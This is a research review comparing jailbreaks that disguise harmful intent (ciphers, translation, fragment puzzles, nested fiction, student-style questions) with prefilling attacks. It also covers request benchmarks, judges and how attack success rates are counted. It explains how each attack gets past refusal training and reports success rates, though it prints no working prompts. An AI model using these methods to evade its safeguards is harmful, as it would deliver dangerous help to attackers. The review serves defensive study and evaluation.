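# Jailbreak attacks that conceal harmful intent, compared with prefilling attacks

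## How refusals work and how the two attacks get around them

A jailbreak is an input that gets a language model to give help its safety training should make it refuse. An intent-concealing attack rewords, encodes, splits or reframes a harmful request so that its purpose is hard to recognise. A prefilling attack leaves the request in plain words and supplies the opening of the model's answer, which the model then continues. Researchers disagree about which of the two attacks exposes the more serious weakness in how developers teach models to refuse.

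### Where a refusal comes from

A language model produces text one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of a word. At each step it assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary. The software picks one, adds it to the text so far and runs the model again. Struppek, Gleave and Pelrine (2026), in *Exposing the Systematic Vulnerability of Open-Weight Models to Prefill Attacks*, write the probability of the token at step *t* as

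$$P(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

where *x* is the user's request and $y_{<t}$ stands for all the tokens of the answer before that step. Each new token therefore depends on the request and on whatever the answer already contains. Nothing in the formula records whether the model or somebody else wrote the earlier part of the answer.

A conversation reaches the model as one long string, so a chat template marks where each message starts and stops. The template wraps every message in special tokens that label it as the developer's standing instructions, the user's message or the reply from the "assistant" (the model). The software puts the user's words in a user block, opens an assistant block after it, and lets the model write there until it produces a token that ends the answer (Dotsinski and Eustratiadis, 2026, *Sockpuppetting*). In most chat products, the user never sees the template and can write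 only in the user block.

A language model first learns to predict text from an enormous, mostly unfiltered collection, and it picks up harmful information in the process. Developers then train it to follow instructions and refuse harmful ones. Dotsinski and Eustratiadis point out that this later training makes the model less likely to produce harmful information on request but does not remove the underlying knowledge. According to Struppek and colleagues, safety training often teaches a model to assign high probability to refusal tokens immediately after a harmful prompt. An answer that starts with an apology usually continues as a refusal.

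### One request, two attacks

*Jailbroken* (Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt, 2023) uses a mild running example in which a user wants help vandalising a road sign. GPT-4 and Claude v1.3, the leading models from OpenAI and Anthropic in spring 2023, both refused when asked directly.

An intent-concealing attack changes *x*, the text the model reads, but the model still writes the whole answer, including the first word. The attacker might replace telltale words with synonyms, translate the request, put it in a cipher, split sensitive words into fragments for the model to reassemble, or present the request as part of a lesson. The attack works when the model can still understand the request but hasn't learned to refuse it in its new wording.

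In a prefilling attack *x* stays as it was, and anyone reading the request can see what it is for. The attacker writes the first *k* tokens of the assistant block, usually a phrase that takes up the request, and the model begins at the token after them:

$$y_{k+1} \sim P(\cdot \mid x, \hat{y}_{1:k})$$

The hat marks the tokens that the attacker supplied. A fixed prefill comes from one template and stays the same however the target model responds. A second model revises an adaptive prefill after each failed attempt.

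Suppose a model opens with a refusal on 99 of every 100 attempts at some harmful request. A user who keeps asking will get a compliant opening about once in a hundred tries, while a prefill supplies one every time. The rest of the response depends on how the model continues after an agreement, and safety training may have covered that situation far less thoroughly than the request alone. Dotsinski and Eustratiadis hypothesize that the continuation is so often harmful because pretraining teaches models to continue the text they are given coherently. On this account, the most likely continuation of an agreement is an actual answer, even when the most likely response to the request alone is a refusal.

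Both attacks differ from optimised suffixes and from weight editing. An optimised suffix is a string of near-gibberish added to a plainly worded request. A search procedure, typically with access to the model's internals, tunes the string until the model is likely to begin its reply by agreeing. Weight editing removes the refusal behaviour from the model itself, so that it answers a plain request with no trick in the input. The categories overlap a little. Dotsinski and Eustratiadis built a hybrid that places the optimised string inside the assistant block.

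### Who can write the model's first words

Prefilling is also an ordinary programming technique, and model providers have recommended it. In an example from an older Anthropic guide, a developer wants product details in JSON, a data format that other programs can read, and starts the answer with an opening curly bracket so that the model skips the introduction. In a long role-play, starting the reply with a character's name in brackets helps the model stay in character. DeepSeek's *Chat Prefix Completion (Beta)* shows how to begin the reply as a block of Python code and stop it when the block closes, so that the model returns code without commentary. Mistral AI's *Prefix Use Cases* lists keeping to one language, saving tokens and resisting jailbreaks, the last presumably because an opening can also push an answer towards refusal.

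Anthropic's *Prompting best practices* mentions two more uses of prefilling: continuing an interrupted answer and steering around unnecessary refusals. The second use works the same way as a prefilling attack, but on requests that the model should have answered anyway.

These attacks depend on how much access the user has to the model. An open-weight model has parameters that anyone can download, so the user controls how it runs. The user assembles the string the model receives and can write in any block. Struppek and colleagues note that the user can also switch off any filter on inputs or outputs, which leaves the model's training as the main safeguard. People can reach a hosted model only through its provider's interface, where the provider can restrict inputs and filter outputs.

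Hosted services differ in whether they allow prefilling. DeepSeek's *Chat Completions API* has a beta setting that forces the model to begin its answer with text the user supplies. Huawei Cloud documents a similar feature for its hosted models on a page it updated in August 2026. Anthropic's interface, from the Claude 4.6 models onwards, returns an error when a request ends in a partly written answer, though earlier models still accept one. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 migration guide* keeps that rule for the newest models. Anthropic says newer models follow instructions well enough to make most prefills unnecessary, and it points developers to a feature that keeps answers in a set format. The change therefore blocks prefilling on these models, but it is weak evidence of how dangerous Anthropic thinks prefilling is.

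An attacker can disguise a request using only a chat box. According to Struppek and colleagues, jailbreaks in the user's message are often easier to carry out once found, but they can be brittle and need reworking when a new model comes out. They say prefilling requires more control over how the model runs but takes very little code.

### The 2023 account of why safety training fails

Later work still starts from the explanation that Wei and colleagues gave in 2023. They proposed two causes.

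Safety training can fail through mismatched generalisation. Pretraining covers a far wider range of text than safety training does, so a model acquires abilities that safety training never reached. A clear example is Base64, a standard way of encoding data as ordinary characters. Large models learned enough Base64 in pretraining to follow instructions written in it, but safety training probably included no such text. GPT-3.5 Turbo, an older and smaller model, could make little sense of the encoded requests, and 91% of its replies were too unclear to classify. GPT-4 was more vulnerable because it could read them, and it answered 34% of a set of 32 harmful requests.

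The other cause was competing objectives. Developers train a single model to continue text plausibly, follow instructions and be safe, and an attacker can write a prompt that makes those aims conflict. Wei and colleagues illustrated this with prefix injection, in which the user's message tells the model to begin its answer with a particular cheerful phrase. The instruction looks harmless, so instruction training favours obeying it, and once the model has written the phrase, a refusal would be unlikely to come next in ordinary prose.

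Prefix injection is similar to prefilling, but the model has to write the opening phrase itself and can refuse to. In tests by Wei and colleagues, prefix injection alone got answers from GPT-4 on 22% of the requests, compared with 6% when the phrase was just a greeting and 3% with no attack. Claude v1.3 refused every time. These results show that the wording of an opening matters, at least for GPT-4. They don't show how well prefilling works, because the tests limited the attacker to a chat interface and ruled out any change to the message history, which excluded prefilling in the sense used here.

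The same experiments covered 30 methods, and the researchers labelled the replies by hand. The 32 requests came from the two companies' own red-teaming (deliberate attempts to provoke bad behaviour), so the companies had already used such examples to inform safety training. An attack success rate is the share of harmful requests for which an attack obtains the harmful help. Single techniques had mixed results, but a combination of several, drawn from both causes, reached a rate of 94% on GPT-4 and 81% on Claude v1.3. For each of the 32 requests, at least one method worked on each model. On a further 317 requests, which the researchers did not look at until they had finished collecting data, at least one of the three best methods worked on 96% with GPT-4 and 99% with Claude v1.3. Wei and colleagues counted any on-topic answer as a success and did not score its accuracy, so these numbers measure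 how often refusal failed, not how useful the answers were.

The 34% figure in the Base64 test came from asking GPT-4 to both read the request and answer in Base64. The rate fell to 9% when only the request was in Base64, and to 6% when only the answer was. Wei and colleagues took this as a sign that what the model has already written in its answer affects whether it then refuses. Their best example of a disguise therefore worked partly because of how the answer began.

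The two views compared here derive roughly from the 2023 paper, with disguises linked to mismatched generalisation and prefilling to competing objectives. The causes match the attacks only loosely, because some pretexts that conceal intent are also attributed to competing objectives. *A Domain-Based Taxonomy of Jailbreak Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models* (2025) classifies a harmful request presented as an innocent educational question this way, and *Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment* (2026) does the same with appeals to education or research. The causes were also hypotheses, as Wei and colleagues had no access to the inside of GPT-4 or Claude and described their confirmation as indirect. Two years later, *A Domain-Based Taxonomy* still called the specific reasons for these failures insufficiently understood.

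### Where researchers disagree

Those who see unrecognised intent as the main weakness worry that more capable models can be attacked with more kinds of disguise. Wei and colleagues argued that larger models and more data would not solve this by themselves, and that safety mechanisms may have to be as sophisticated as the model they protect. For example, a filter cannot flag a message it cannot decode. *Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment* also hypothesises that a model can resist several techniques individually but fail when they are combined, because the combination is less like anything in its safety training.

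Other researchers attribute the weakness to the opening of the answer. If safety training mostly changes the first few words, a finding known as shallow alignment, a model could correctly identify a request as harmful and still fulfil it once an attacker has supplied those words. Struppek and colleagues tested 50 open-weight models and found none that fully resisted prefilling, and they describe the method as particularly effective where alignment is shallow. *Improving LLM Safety Alignment with Dual-Objective Optimization* (2025) proposes training the model to refuse even when part of an unsafe answer is already there. It also proposes removing some of the harmful knowledge, which would help whichever attack was used.

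A single ranking of attacks also may not hold across models. Mia, Wu and colleagues (2026) ran nine established jailbreaks against Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small open-weight model from Meta, using 50 harmful requests. With no added defence, an optimised suffix never succeeded, a cipher succeeded on 40% of the requests, and a genetic search for readable prompts succeeded on 76%. One defence cut the cipher's success rate to zero but left the genetic search at 66%. In a separate comparison that also weighed usefulness and cost, the best defence for Llama was not the best for a Qwen model. The study did not test prefilling, so it doesn't show where prefilling would rank. But because success rates varied so much on a single model, a claim that disguise beats prefilling, or the reverse, means little unless it specifies the model, the version of each attack and the defences in place.

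## The public request sets and how success is counted

An attack success rate also depends on which harmful requests the researchers sent, how many times they tried each one, and which judge they used. A judge is the rule, model or person used to decide whether an answer counts as a successful attack. Changing the judge or the number of tries can shift the rate by tens of percentage points, even when the attack and the target model stay the same.

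### What the request sets contain

Most request sets list harmful requests in plain words. Researchers apply the attack afterwards, so they can use the same list to test both disguises and prefills.

AdvBench comes from *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* (Zou, Wang and colleagues, 2023), which also introduced a widely tested optimised suffix. The paper describes 500 harmful instructions and a separate test of 500 harmful strings that an attacker tries to make the model reproduce exactly. *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks* (Souly, Lu and colleagues, 2024) gives the number of instructions as 520. AdvBench's topics include threats, misinformation, discrimination, cybercrime and dangerous advice.

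A language model generated AdvBench's instructions, and many of them are nearly the same. Souly and colleagues found that 24 of the 520 are requests for bomb-making instructions. *The AI Safety Illusion*, a post on the forum LessWrong, compared the requests in pairs. More than 70% of them had a similarity score above 0.9, and more than 11% were near-duplicates with a score above 0.99. A model that refuses one bomb request will probably refuse most of the others, so the full list is less informative than 520 distinct requests would be. Some experiments, including those by Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026) in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, use a subset of 50 requests chosen to avoid duplicates.

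Souly and colleagues built StrongREJECT to avoid such faults. Its 313 requests cover illegal goods and services, non-violent crime, hate and discrimination, disinformation, violence, and sexual content. About 70% are new, and another 10% come from AdvBench. The researchers kept a request only if the major providers' latest models refused it and a person with internet access could write a good answer within an hour. The time limit makes answers easy to check and keeps published answers from adding to the danger. It also means the set can't be used to measure how much an attack would help someone seeking hard-to-find information.

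Several other sets are in common use. *JailbreakBench* (Chao, Debenedetti and colleagues, 2024) has 100 harmful behaviours based on OpenAI's usage policies, some new and some taken from AdvBench and other earlier work. It stores finished attack prompts separately, so other researchers can rerun the same attack. MaliciousInstruct has 100 requests and comes from a study of how sampling settings affect safety. HEx-PHI has 330 requests, divided equally among 11 categories of prohibited use.

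*HarmBench* (2024) introduced a set of requests and compared 18 attack methods on 33 models. According to *A Systematic Review of Algorithmic Red Teaming Methodologies for Assurance and Security* (2026), its requests come in standard, copyright, multimodal and contextual forms, and the contextual ones place a harmful aim inside a realistic story or personal situation. Unlike the usual plainly worded requests, these may already be partly disguised before any attack begins.

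*Exploring Jailbreak Attacks on LLMs through Intent Concealment and Diversion* (Cui, Mao and colleagues, 2025) introduces BiSceneEval, along with an attack that breaks a request into fragments and hides them in a reasoning task. One part of the set holds 319 requests about contraband, malware, evading the law, self-harm, sexual content and violence, drawn from crime discussions on Reddit and from AdvBench. The other part holds 433 toxic texts from two existing collections of hateful and offensive language, and tests whether an attacker can get a model to generate matching text.

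Cui and colleagues removed duplicates by comparing how well pairs of texts compressed together, since texts that share material compress well. Six specialists in linguistics and security then reviewed the entries, and an OpenAI moderation model scored them for toxicity. The researchers dropped entries that scored below 0.9. That filter favours entries whose wording is obviously harmful, which probably also have the most for a disguise to conceal.

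### Requests that were never clearly forbidden

A success rate means little if the model should have answered the request anyway. Souly and colleagues point to a MaliciousInstruct request about marijuana edibles, which are legal in many places and which GPT-4 readily discussed. *JailbreakRadar* (Chu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) tests 17 attacks on its own list of 160 questions, and two people checked that each question broke a provider's rules. Llama 3 still answered 39% of them with no attack.

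In *Comparison requires valid measurement*, Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) reviewed the same 160 questions and found some that don't break the rules under any reasonable reading, such as a request for tips on using adult dating apps. Of the ten questions about political activities, they judged one a clear violation of OpenAI's policy, seven borderline and two clearly acceptable.

Dual-use requests can inflate the measured success of attacks that conceal intent. *ClearHarm* (Hollinsworth, McKenzie and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a StrongREJECT request for a bot to automate hate speech on social media. If an attacker deletes the word "hate", the request is for an ordinary posting bot, which any developer would allow a model to help with, and the answer is still useful for the original purpose. A test would count this as defeating the safety training, although the model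 did nothing wrong by the standard of the request it received. Prefilling attacks don't gain successes this way, because the model still sees the harmful request in full.

ClearHarm is meant to exclude these cases. Its 179 requests concern biological, chemical, nuclear, conventional and cyber weapons, and ask for information whose only use is to cause harm. Hollinsworth and colleagues asked Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet to propose categories of request that models should refuse, chose five, and had it write examples in varied grammatical forms. In their internal tests, many results that looked very strong on older sets were much weaker on ClearHarm.

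ClearHarm is also small, narrow and written by a model. Struppek and colleagues add that its requests are mostly general questions that take little reasoning to answer.

The choice of request set can therefore bias a comparison between the two attacks. Researchers have tested disguises on AdvBench, BiSceneEval and StrongREJECT, where rewording a request can sometimes remove the harm along with the telltale words. Struppek and colleagues tested prefilling mainly on ClearHarm, with StrongREJECT as a supplement, and other researchers have tested it on AdvBench and HEx-PHI. A disguise's high success rate on AdvBench doesn't measure the same thing as a prefill's high success rate on ClearHarm.

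### How judges decide, and where they go wrong

String matching is the simplest judge. It searches the response for stock refusal phrases, such as an apology, and counts the attack as successful if it finds none. It takes little compute and is repeatable, but it doesn't check whether the response contains anything harmful or even answers the question.

This weakness is especially clear when requests are disguised. Nguyen and colleagues translated 50 AdvBench requests into four languages with little training data, including Zulu and Scots Gaelic, sent them to three small open-weight models, and translated the answers back. The success rate was 96.0% by string matching but 2.7% when a model scored the same attack against a written rubric. The researchers read the 50 final answers selected for Vicuna, one of the three models, and found that 31 only translated the request back into English, apparently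 because the model took translation to be the task.

A model judge reads the request and the answer and decides whether the answer is harmful. Some judges are general models given instructions, and others are classifiers trained on labelled examples. They can disagree widely. In the same experiments, a trained classifier scored the translation attack at 62.7%, far higher than the rubric judge did. It scored an attack that hides the request in layers of fiction at zero, while the rubric judge scored it at 37.3%. Nguyen and colleagues had no independent labels for the answers, so they couldn't tell which judge was wrong in each case.

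A graded rubric measures how useful an answer is, rather than only whether the model refused. The StrongREJECT judge is a language model that decides whether the answer is a refusal and rates how specific and how convincing it is, each from 1 to 5. After rescaling those ratings to run from 0 to 1, the score is

$$\text{score} = (1 - \text{refused}) \times \frac{\text{specific} + \text{convincing}}{2}$$

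where *refused* is 1 for a refusal and 0 otherwise. An answer rated 4 for specificity and 3 for conviction gets 0.75 and 0.5 after rescaling, for a score of 0.625. A refusal scores zero, and so does a compliant answer with nothing specific or convincing in it.

To check the StrongREJECT rubric, Souly and colleagues had five people label 1,361 answers and treated the median rating as correct. On a scale from 0 to 1, string matching overestimated success by 0.484 on average. The rubric overestimated it by 0.012 and HarmBench's trained classifier by 0.013, while OpenAI's moderation tool underestimated it by 0.161. The rubric may be less accurate when another model applies it. Nguyen and colleagues used Qwen3-30B as their rubric judge and acknowledge that nobody had validated it for that purpose.

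Prefilling causes a different kind of error, since an answer can begin with agreement and then turn into a refusal. A judge that checks only the opening words would count this as a success, even though the attacker wrote the agreement. A string matcher that searches the whole answer would count it as a failure only if the refusal used a phrase on its list, so an unusually worded refusal could count as a success. Struppek and colleagues avoided part of the problem by showing their judges only the original request and the text the model itself wrote.

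A polite refusal can also follow detailed harmful instructions. This can happen when a prefill is placed in the reasoning channel, a separate text that some models write before the answer. Struppek and colleagues counted these cases as successes because the harmful content in the reasoning was usually well organised, often as step-by-step instructions or executable code. String matching over the whole answer would miss them, and they would score zero on a rubric if the judge treated the final refusal as decisive. An answer counted only if both of the study's model judges rated it strongly helpful, with a threshold of 0.8 for the judge that gave graded scores. Manual checks still found a few false positives and false negatives.

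Using the same judge for every attack doesn't remove these distortions. Chouldechova and colleagues give the expected measured rate as

$$E(\text{ASR}) = \text{TPR}\,\alpha + \text{FPR}\,(1-\alpha)$$

Here α is the true success rate, TPR is the share of real successes that the judge accepts, and FPR is the share of failures it wrongly accepts. Suppose two attacks each truly succeed half the time. If the judge accepts 90% of successes and 30% of failures for the first attack, the measured rate is 60%. If it accepts 76% of successes and 16% of failures for the second, the measured rate is 46%. The judge is right 80% of the time on both, yet the first attack looks 14 percentage points stronger. Chouldechova and colleagues recommend reporting a judge's errors separately for each model and attack, which would matter a lot when one attack produces garbled translations and the other produces half-refusals.

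### The best strategy and any strategy

Researchers who try several versions of an attack can report two quite different success rates. The best-strategy rate picks the one strategy that works on the most requests. The any-strategy rate counts a request as broken if at least one strategy works on it. If *S(r, a)* is 1 when strategy *a* succeeds on request *r* and 0 when it fails, and there are *n* requests, then

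$$\text{ASR}_{\text{best}} = \max_a \frac{1}{n}\sum_r S(r,a)$$

$$\text{ASR}_{\text{any}} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_r \max_a S(r,a)$$

If one strategy works on requests 1 to 6 in a set of ten and another works on requests 5 to 9, the best-strategy rate is 60%, but the any-strategy rate is 90%, because both strategies fail only on request 10. In the tests by Zou and colleagues, the best optimised suffix worked on 34.5% of 388 requests with GPT-4, and at least one of the suffixes worked on 46.9%.

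The best-strategy rate applies to an attacker who settles on one method, and the any-strategy rate applies to one who tries methods until one works. The second attacker must be able to recognise a good answer, which may be hard for someone who doesn't know the subject.

Struppek and colleagues tested 23 kinds of fixed prefill and wrote five variants of each for every request. They counted a strategy as successful on a request if any variant worked. Their any-strategy rate therefore allows 115 tries per request. Even their best-strategy rate allows five, and they chose the best strategy after seeing the results.

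### Why a baseline needs equal tries

Repeated tries raise a success rate even when nothing about the attack improves. If each try succeeds independently with probability *p*, the chance of at least one success in *K* tries is

$$1 - (1-p)^K$$

With a 1% chance per try, an attacker has about a 5% chance of succeeding at least once in five tries and about a 69% chance in 115. With a 5% chance per try, those figures rise to about 23% and 99.7%. An attack that reaches 99% after 115 tries may therefore have added little if the model already answered 5% of plain requests.

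Real requests don't all have the same chance of success. If 1% of requests work every time and the rest never do, the average success rate is 1% per try, but the share of requests that succeed at least once is also 1%, even after 115 tries. Chouldechova and colleagues sampled answers from two Llama 2 models to the 100 MaliciousInstruct requests, varying temperature, which controls how randomly the software picks each token, and other sampling settings. The success rate for a single try stayed near 20% except at the highest temperatures. The rate for at least one success in 49 tries rose with temperature, because more requests went from almost no chance of success to a small one.

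Giving attacks unequal numbers of tries has distorted published comparisons. Chouldechova and colleagues examined a study that reported success rates of 89% for a method that varies sampling settings and 31% for an optimised suffix. The sampling method had 392 answers per request to choose from, while the suffix had one. They also sent the 160 JailbreakRadar questions to Llama 2 without any attack, 50 times each at a high temperature, and got at least one success on 83% of the questions. The strongest attack in the original comparison had scored 88%, though with a different judge.

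Extra tries can inflate the success rate when the judge is lenient, since each answer is another chance for the judge to count a success wrongly. On Llama 2, none of the three judges that Nguyen and colleagues used counted any successes after a single plain try at each of the 50 AdvBench requests. After 100 plain tries at each request, the success rate was 100% by string matching, 80% by the trained classifier and 50% by the rubric. The researchers' informal reading suggested about 42%. Some answers that passed were incoherent text containing words from the request.

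For a fair baseline, researchers send the plain request as many times as they try the attack, with the same sampling settings and judge. Struppek and colleagues did this with 115 plain tries per request, and one version of DeepSeek-R1, a large open-weight model, gave harmful help at least once on 83% of ClearHarm requests without any prefill. A success rate near 100% with prefilling is therefore much weaker evidence of the attack's effect on that model than on one that almost always refuses plain requests.

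A fair comparison between two attacks also requires giving each the same number of tries. On Vicuna, Nguyen and colleagues first gave the layered-fiction attack one answer per request and a rewriting attack up to 25. The rewriting attack succeeded more often, 64% to 32%. When they allowed each attack at most five answers, the fiction attack succeeded more often, 66% to 16%. The change also cut the rewriting attack from five separate searches to one, so the number of answers may not explain the whole reversal. Even with equal tries, some attacks use more computation because they call a second model to write each new prompt.

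### What the attacks cost in answer quality

A jailbreak can get past a refusal and still produce a poor answer. Souly and colleagues became suspicious when they tried to reproduce a published attack that translated requests into Scots Gaelic and reportedly succeeded 43% of the time on GPT-4. Most of the full answers were vague or incoherent. The team called such results empty jailbreaks and tested 37 methods on GPT-4o, GPT-3.5 Turbo and Llama 3.1 70B, using all 313 StrongREJECT requests. Most methods scored poorly. The best single method averaged 0.74 on GPT-4o, although picking the best method for each request raised the average to 0.95.

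A low score could mean that the model still refused or that the attack had made it less capable. To separate the two, the researchers ran the same 37 methods on Dolphin, a model trained to drop its refusals. Dolphin would answer the plain requests anyway, so any fall in quality had to come from the attack. The researchers also tested GPT-4o on 171 harmless multiple-choice questions from a general knowledge test, with the methods applied to the questions. In both experiments, the methods that were best at preventing refusals tended to damage the answers more. Two exceptions, which use a second model to rephrase the request or argue for it, scored well on the StrongREJECT scale.

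The Dolphin test still relied on a model to rate harmful answers. In *The Jailbreak Tax*, Nikolić, Sun and colleagues (2025) replaced such ratings with questions that have known correct answers. They used 1,000 multiple-choice questions on biosecurity, 1,000 school maths problems and a set of harder competition problems. They made models refuse questions on these subjects, through standing instructions or further training, and then used jailbreaks to make the models answer. For Claude 3.5 Haiku, they instead reworded maths problems to mention topics such as bombs or drug trafficking, which triggered the model's existing safety training.

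They defined the jailbreak tax as the share of the original accuracy that an attack destroys:

$$\text{tax} = \frac{\text{accuracy before} - \text{accuracy after}}{\text{accuracy before}}$$

Accuracy after the attack covers only the questions the model answered, so a refusal doesn't count as a wrong answer. Llama 3.1 70B originally got 93.9% of the school maths problems right, and with a tax of 91% it would get about 8% right.

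That 91% came from PAIR, an attack in which a second model keeps rewriting the request, often adding a fictional scenario or an emotional appeal. On the hardest competition problems, PAIR eliminated more than 80% of the original accuracy, and translation and TAP, a related rewriting attack, each eliminated more than 40%. Many-shot jailbreaking, which fills the prompt with examples of a model complying, reduced accuracy only slightly, but it got past the refusals on fewer than 20% of the biosecurity questions when the model had standing instructions to refuse. Further training to remove the refusals also preserved most of the accuracy.

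On Claude 3.5 Haiku, PAIR and TAP got answers more than 99% of the time, and the largest loss of accuracy for any attack was 26%. The loss was no smaller for larger Llama models, and it didn't rise steadily with the difficulty of the problem. An attack's success rate also didn't predict how much accuracy was lost.

Rewriting attacks may lose accuracy because they change the question as well as its setting. Nikolić and colleagues tried to limit this by telling the rewriting model in TAP, and in one version of PAIR, not to change the question. The cause may not matter to a real attacker, because an altered question still gets the wrong answer. The results suggest that a disguise has to keep enough of the original request for the model to solve it, a difficulty that a prefill avoids.

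*The Jailbreak Tax* tested eight attacks, none of which was a prefill. The closest evidence is from Struppek and colleagues, who added prefills to ordinary maths problems. GPT-OSS-120B, an open-weight OpenAI model, scored 96.2% without a prefill and lost between 10 and 54 percentage points with most general-purpose prefills that skipped its reasoning. It lost 4.8 points with a prefill that was written for it and kept the reasoning. Two Qwen3-Next models lost little or nothing with most prefills. These models had no reason to refuse the problems, so the test is closer to Souly and colleagues' experiment with harmless questions than to a measurement of the jailbreak tax. The results suggest that prefilling can reduce accuracy only slightly when the model still reasons, but no common test has yet compared a prefill with a disguise on questions the model was trained to refuse.

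## The case that models fail to recognise disguised intent

The argument for treating disguise as the more serious weakness has two parts. First, anyone with a chat box can reword a request, while prefilling requires control over the start of the model's answer. Second, developers train models to refuse requests that look harmful, so even a model that refuses these firmly will not refuse a harmful request that it takes for a puzzle, a story or a student's question.

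Any rule strict enough to catch every disguised request, such as refusing everything near a dangerous subject, would also turn away many nurses, novelists, security engineers and others with good reasons to ask. Prefilling doesn't make a harmful request look like one of these legitimate questions.

A disguise can also carry over into the model's answer and hide the harm from filters. In *DeepInception*, Li, Zhou and colleagues (2023) had models produce harmful material inside stories, then ran the stories through two safety classifiers, OpenAI's moderation tool and Meta's Llama Guard. Both classifiers passed every GPT-4 story that a model judge had given the highest harm rating, and each passed 90% of the GPT-3.5 stories with that rating. The experiment can't show whether the classifiers missed harmful content because it looked like fiction or the judge overrated the harm.

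Attackers disguise requests in five main ways, and many published attacks combine several of them.

### Changed encoding, language or layout

An attacker can write a request in cipher, translate it, present it as code, or draw its key words in ASCII art. All four methods exploit mismatched generalisation, as the Base64 attack did in 2023.

More recently, Mia and colleagues tested attacks on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, using GPT-5-mini to judge the answers and checking its decisions by hand. The cipher they tested succeeded on 40% of requests. CodeChameleon, which hides a request inside a programming task, succeeded on 62%, more than any of the other eight attacks except the genetic search.

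Li and colleagues also tested a cipher attack, but they reported a harm score rather than a success rate. A model judge rated each answer from 1 for a refusal to 5 for full compliance, and the researchers expressed the average as a percentage of 5, so a model that refuses everything scores 20%. The cipher attack scored 20.0% on Llama-2 and 27.2% on Vicuna, two small open-weight models that may have been unable to follow the cipher. It scored 64.8% on GPT-4o, but 43.6% on GPT-4 and 81.6% on the less capable GPT-3.5. A disguise can work only if the model is able to read it, but among models that can, the more capable ones aren't always more vulnerable.

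This cipher attack also relied on the developer's standing instructions, which an ordinary chat user can't write. Anyone with chat access can try the translation attack, but the evidence that it works is weaker because the reported successes include vague answers and replies that only translated the request.

### Splitting a request into parts

Splitting attacks cut a harmful request into pieces that look harmless individually. The model recovers the meaning while working on another task, such as solving a puzzle, and may then answer the request without considering whether it should.

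Cui and colleagues built an attack called ICE on this idea. Their software divides a request into nested fragments based on its grammar and mixes in related words. It then gives the model a reasoning exercise whose solution is the original request. The attacker sends one message and doesn't revise it.

ICE succeeded on 98.3% of the 520 AdvBench requests with GPT-3.5, 72.6% with GPT-4, 83.2% with Claude 2 and 63.0% with Llama 2, as judged by GPT-4o. The strongest earlier method in the comparison was ReNeLLM, which Ding and colleagues introduced in 2024. ReNeLLM uses a language model to reword the request without changing its meaning, then places it inside another task, such as completing a piece of code. If the target refuses, the attack repeats the process. With up to 20 tries per request, ReNeLLM reached 58.9% on GPT-4 and 51.2% on Llama 2. ICE did better with a single try, so extra attempts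 can't explain its advantage.

ICE's measured success rates were lower when people judged the answers. On the question-answering part of BiSceneEval, an answer first counted as a success if it passed both a keyword check and a model judge, and ICE succeeded on 98.1% of requests with GPT-4o. Human experts put the rate at 75.1% for GPT-4o, 49.2% for Claude 3 and 46.9% for Llama 3.1 405B. These rates are still high for an attack that uses one message.

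Cui and colleagues attribute the attack's success to poor multi-step reasoning, in which working on the puzzle keeps the model from tracking the danger. If they are right, models that reason at length before answering should resist the attack better, though the researchers left this as an open question. Their results also show that the attack can fail when a model reasons too poorly to complete the task. When asked to reproduce toxic texts from fragments, GPT-3.5 succeeded only 53.2% of the time, and 93% of its failures came from incomplete reconstruction.

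DrAttack, an older splitting attack, breaks a request into phrases and shows the model how to reassemble a harmless request with the same structure. In *A Simple and Efficient Learning-Style Prompting for LLM Jailbreaking*, Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026) found that it succeeded on 82% of requests with GPT-3.5, but 2% with o1 and none with o3, two OpenAI models that reason before answering. This doesn't show that ICE would fail too, but it does make the 2025 figures for ICE a poor guide to later models.

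### Fictional, professional and educational framing

Crime novels, safety courses and chemistry textbooks contain much of the information that people seek for harmful reasons. A framing attack places a harmful request in one of these innocent settings, and the model cannot check whether the setting is real.

*DeepInception* is an early and extreme case. Li and colleagues took their inspiration from Stanley Milgram's obedience experiments, in which volunteers gave what they believed were electric shocks because an authority figure told them to continue. The attack asks for a story whose characters invent further stories, several layers deep, and the harmful material emerges from what the characters discuss. The researchers describe this as hypnotising the model, but they also offer an explanation in terms of probability. If *X* is the harmful request, *X′* the fictional frame, *H′* the story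 and *H* the harmful content, then

$$P(H, H' \mid X, X') = P(H \mid H', X, X') \times P(H' \mid X, X')$$

The model may be very unlikely to produce *H* in reply to *X* alone. But it is quite likely to start a story when asked, and *H* may then be a natural continuation. To check this, Li and colleagues measured the probability Llama-2 assigned to a set of harmful passages after different openings. It was higher after the model's own nested story than after its reply to a persuasive pretext or to the plain request. Part of the nested story's effect therefore comes from text the model has already written.

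On 50 AdvBench requests, the nested story had a harm score of 42.8% on Llama-2, while the rewriting attack PAIR scored 20%, the lowest possible. The nested story scored 41.6% on GPT-4 and 46.4% on GPT-4o. These scores correspond to an average rating of a little over 2 out of 5, which suggests that many replies were refusals or generalities. The attack barely worked on requests from JailbreakBench, scoring 22.8% on GPT-4o and 21.6% on Llama-3-8B. Its score on GPT-3.5 also fell, from 55.6% on AdvBench to 22.2% on JailbreakBench, so the choice of requests accounts for at least part of the difference. The attack still worked in 2026, when Mia and colleagues reran it on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and counted successes on 42% of AdvBench requests.

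Luo and colleagues instead removed most of the fiction. They had noticed that chatbots, after refusing a request, sometimes offered to discuss the subject if the user was curious. Their attack turns a harmful instruction into a few short questions that a student might ask. They used Google's Gemini to write the questions, and human reviewers checked that a full answer would still serve the original purpose. The prompts averaged 25 words, compared with about 80 for PAIR and nearly 1,000 for DrAttack.

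Across 22 models and 50 AdvBench requests, the questions had an average success rate of 75%. Sixteen of the models had refused every request in its plain form. The method had the highest or joint-highest success rate on 17 models in a comparison with PAP, which wraps the request in a persuasive scenario, MasterKey, which begins with a role-play command, PAIR and DrAttack.

| Model | Learning-style questions | PAP | PAIR | DrAttack | MasterKey |
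|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 56% | 66% | 30% | 82% | 0% |
| GPT-4o | 92% | 84% | 24% | 32% | 0% |
| o1 | 62% | 54% | 14% | 2% | 0% |
| o3 | 18% | 2% | 6% | 0% | 0% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 98% | 62% | 20% | 8% | 6% |
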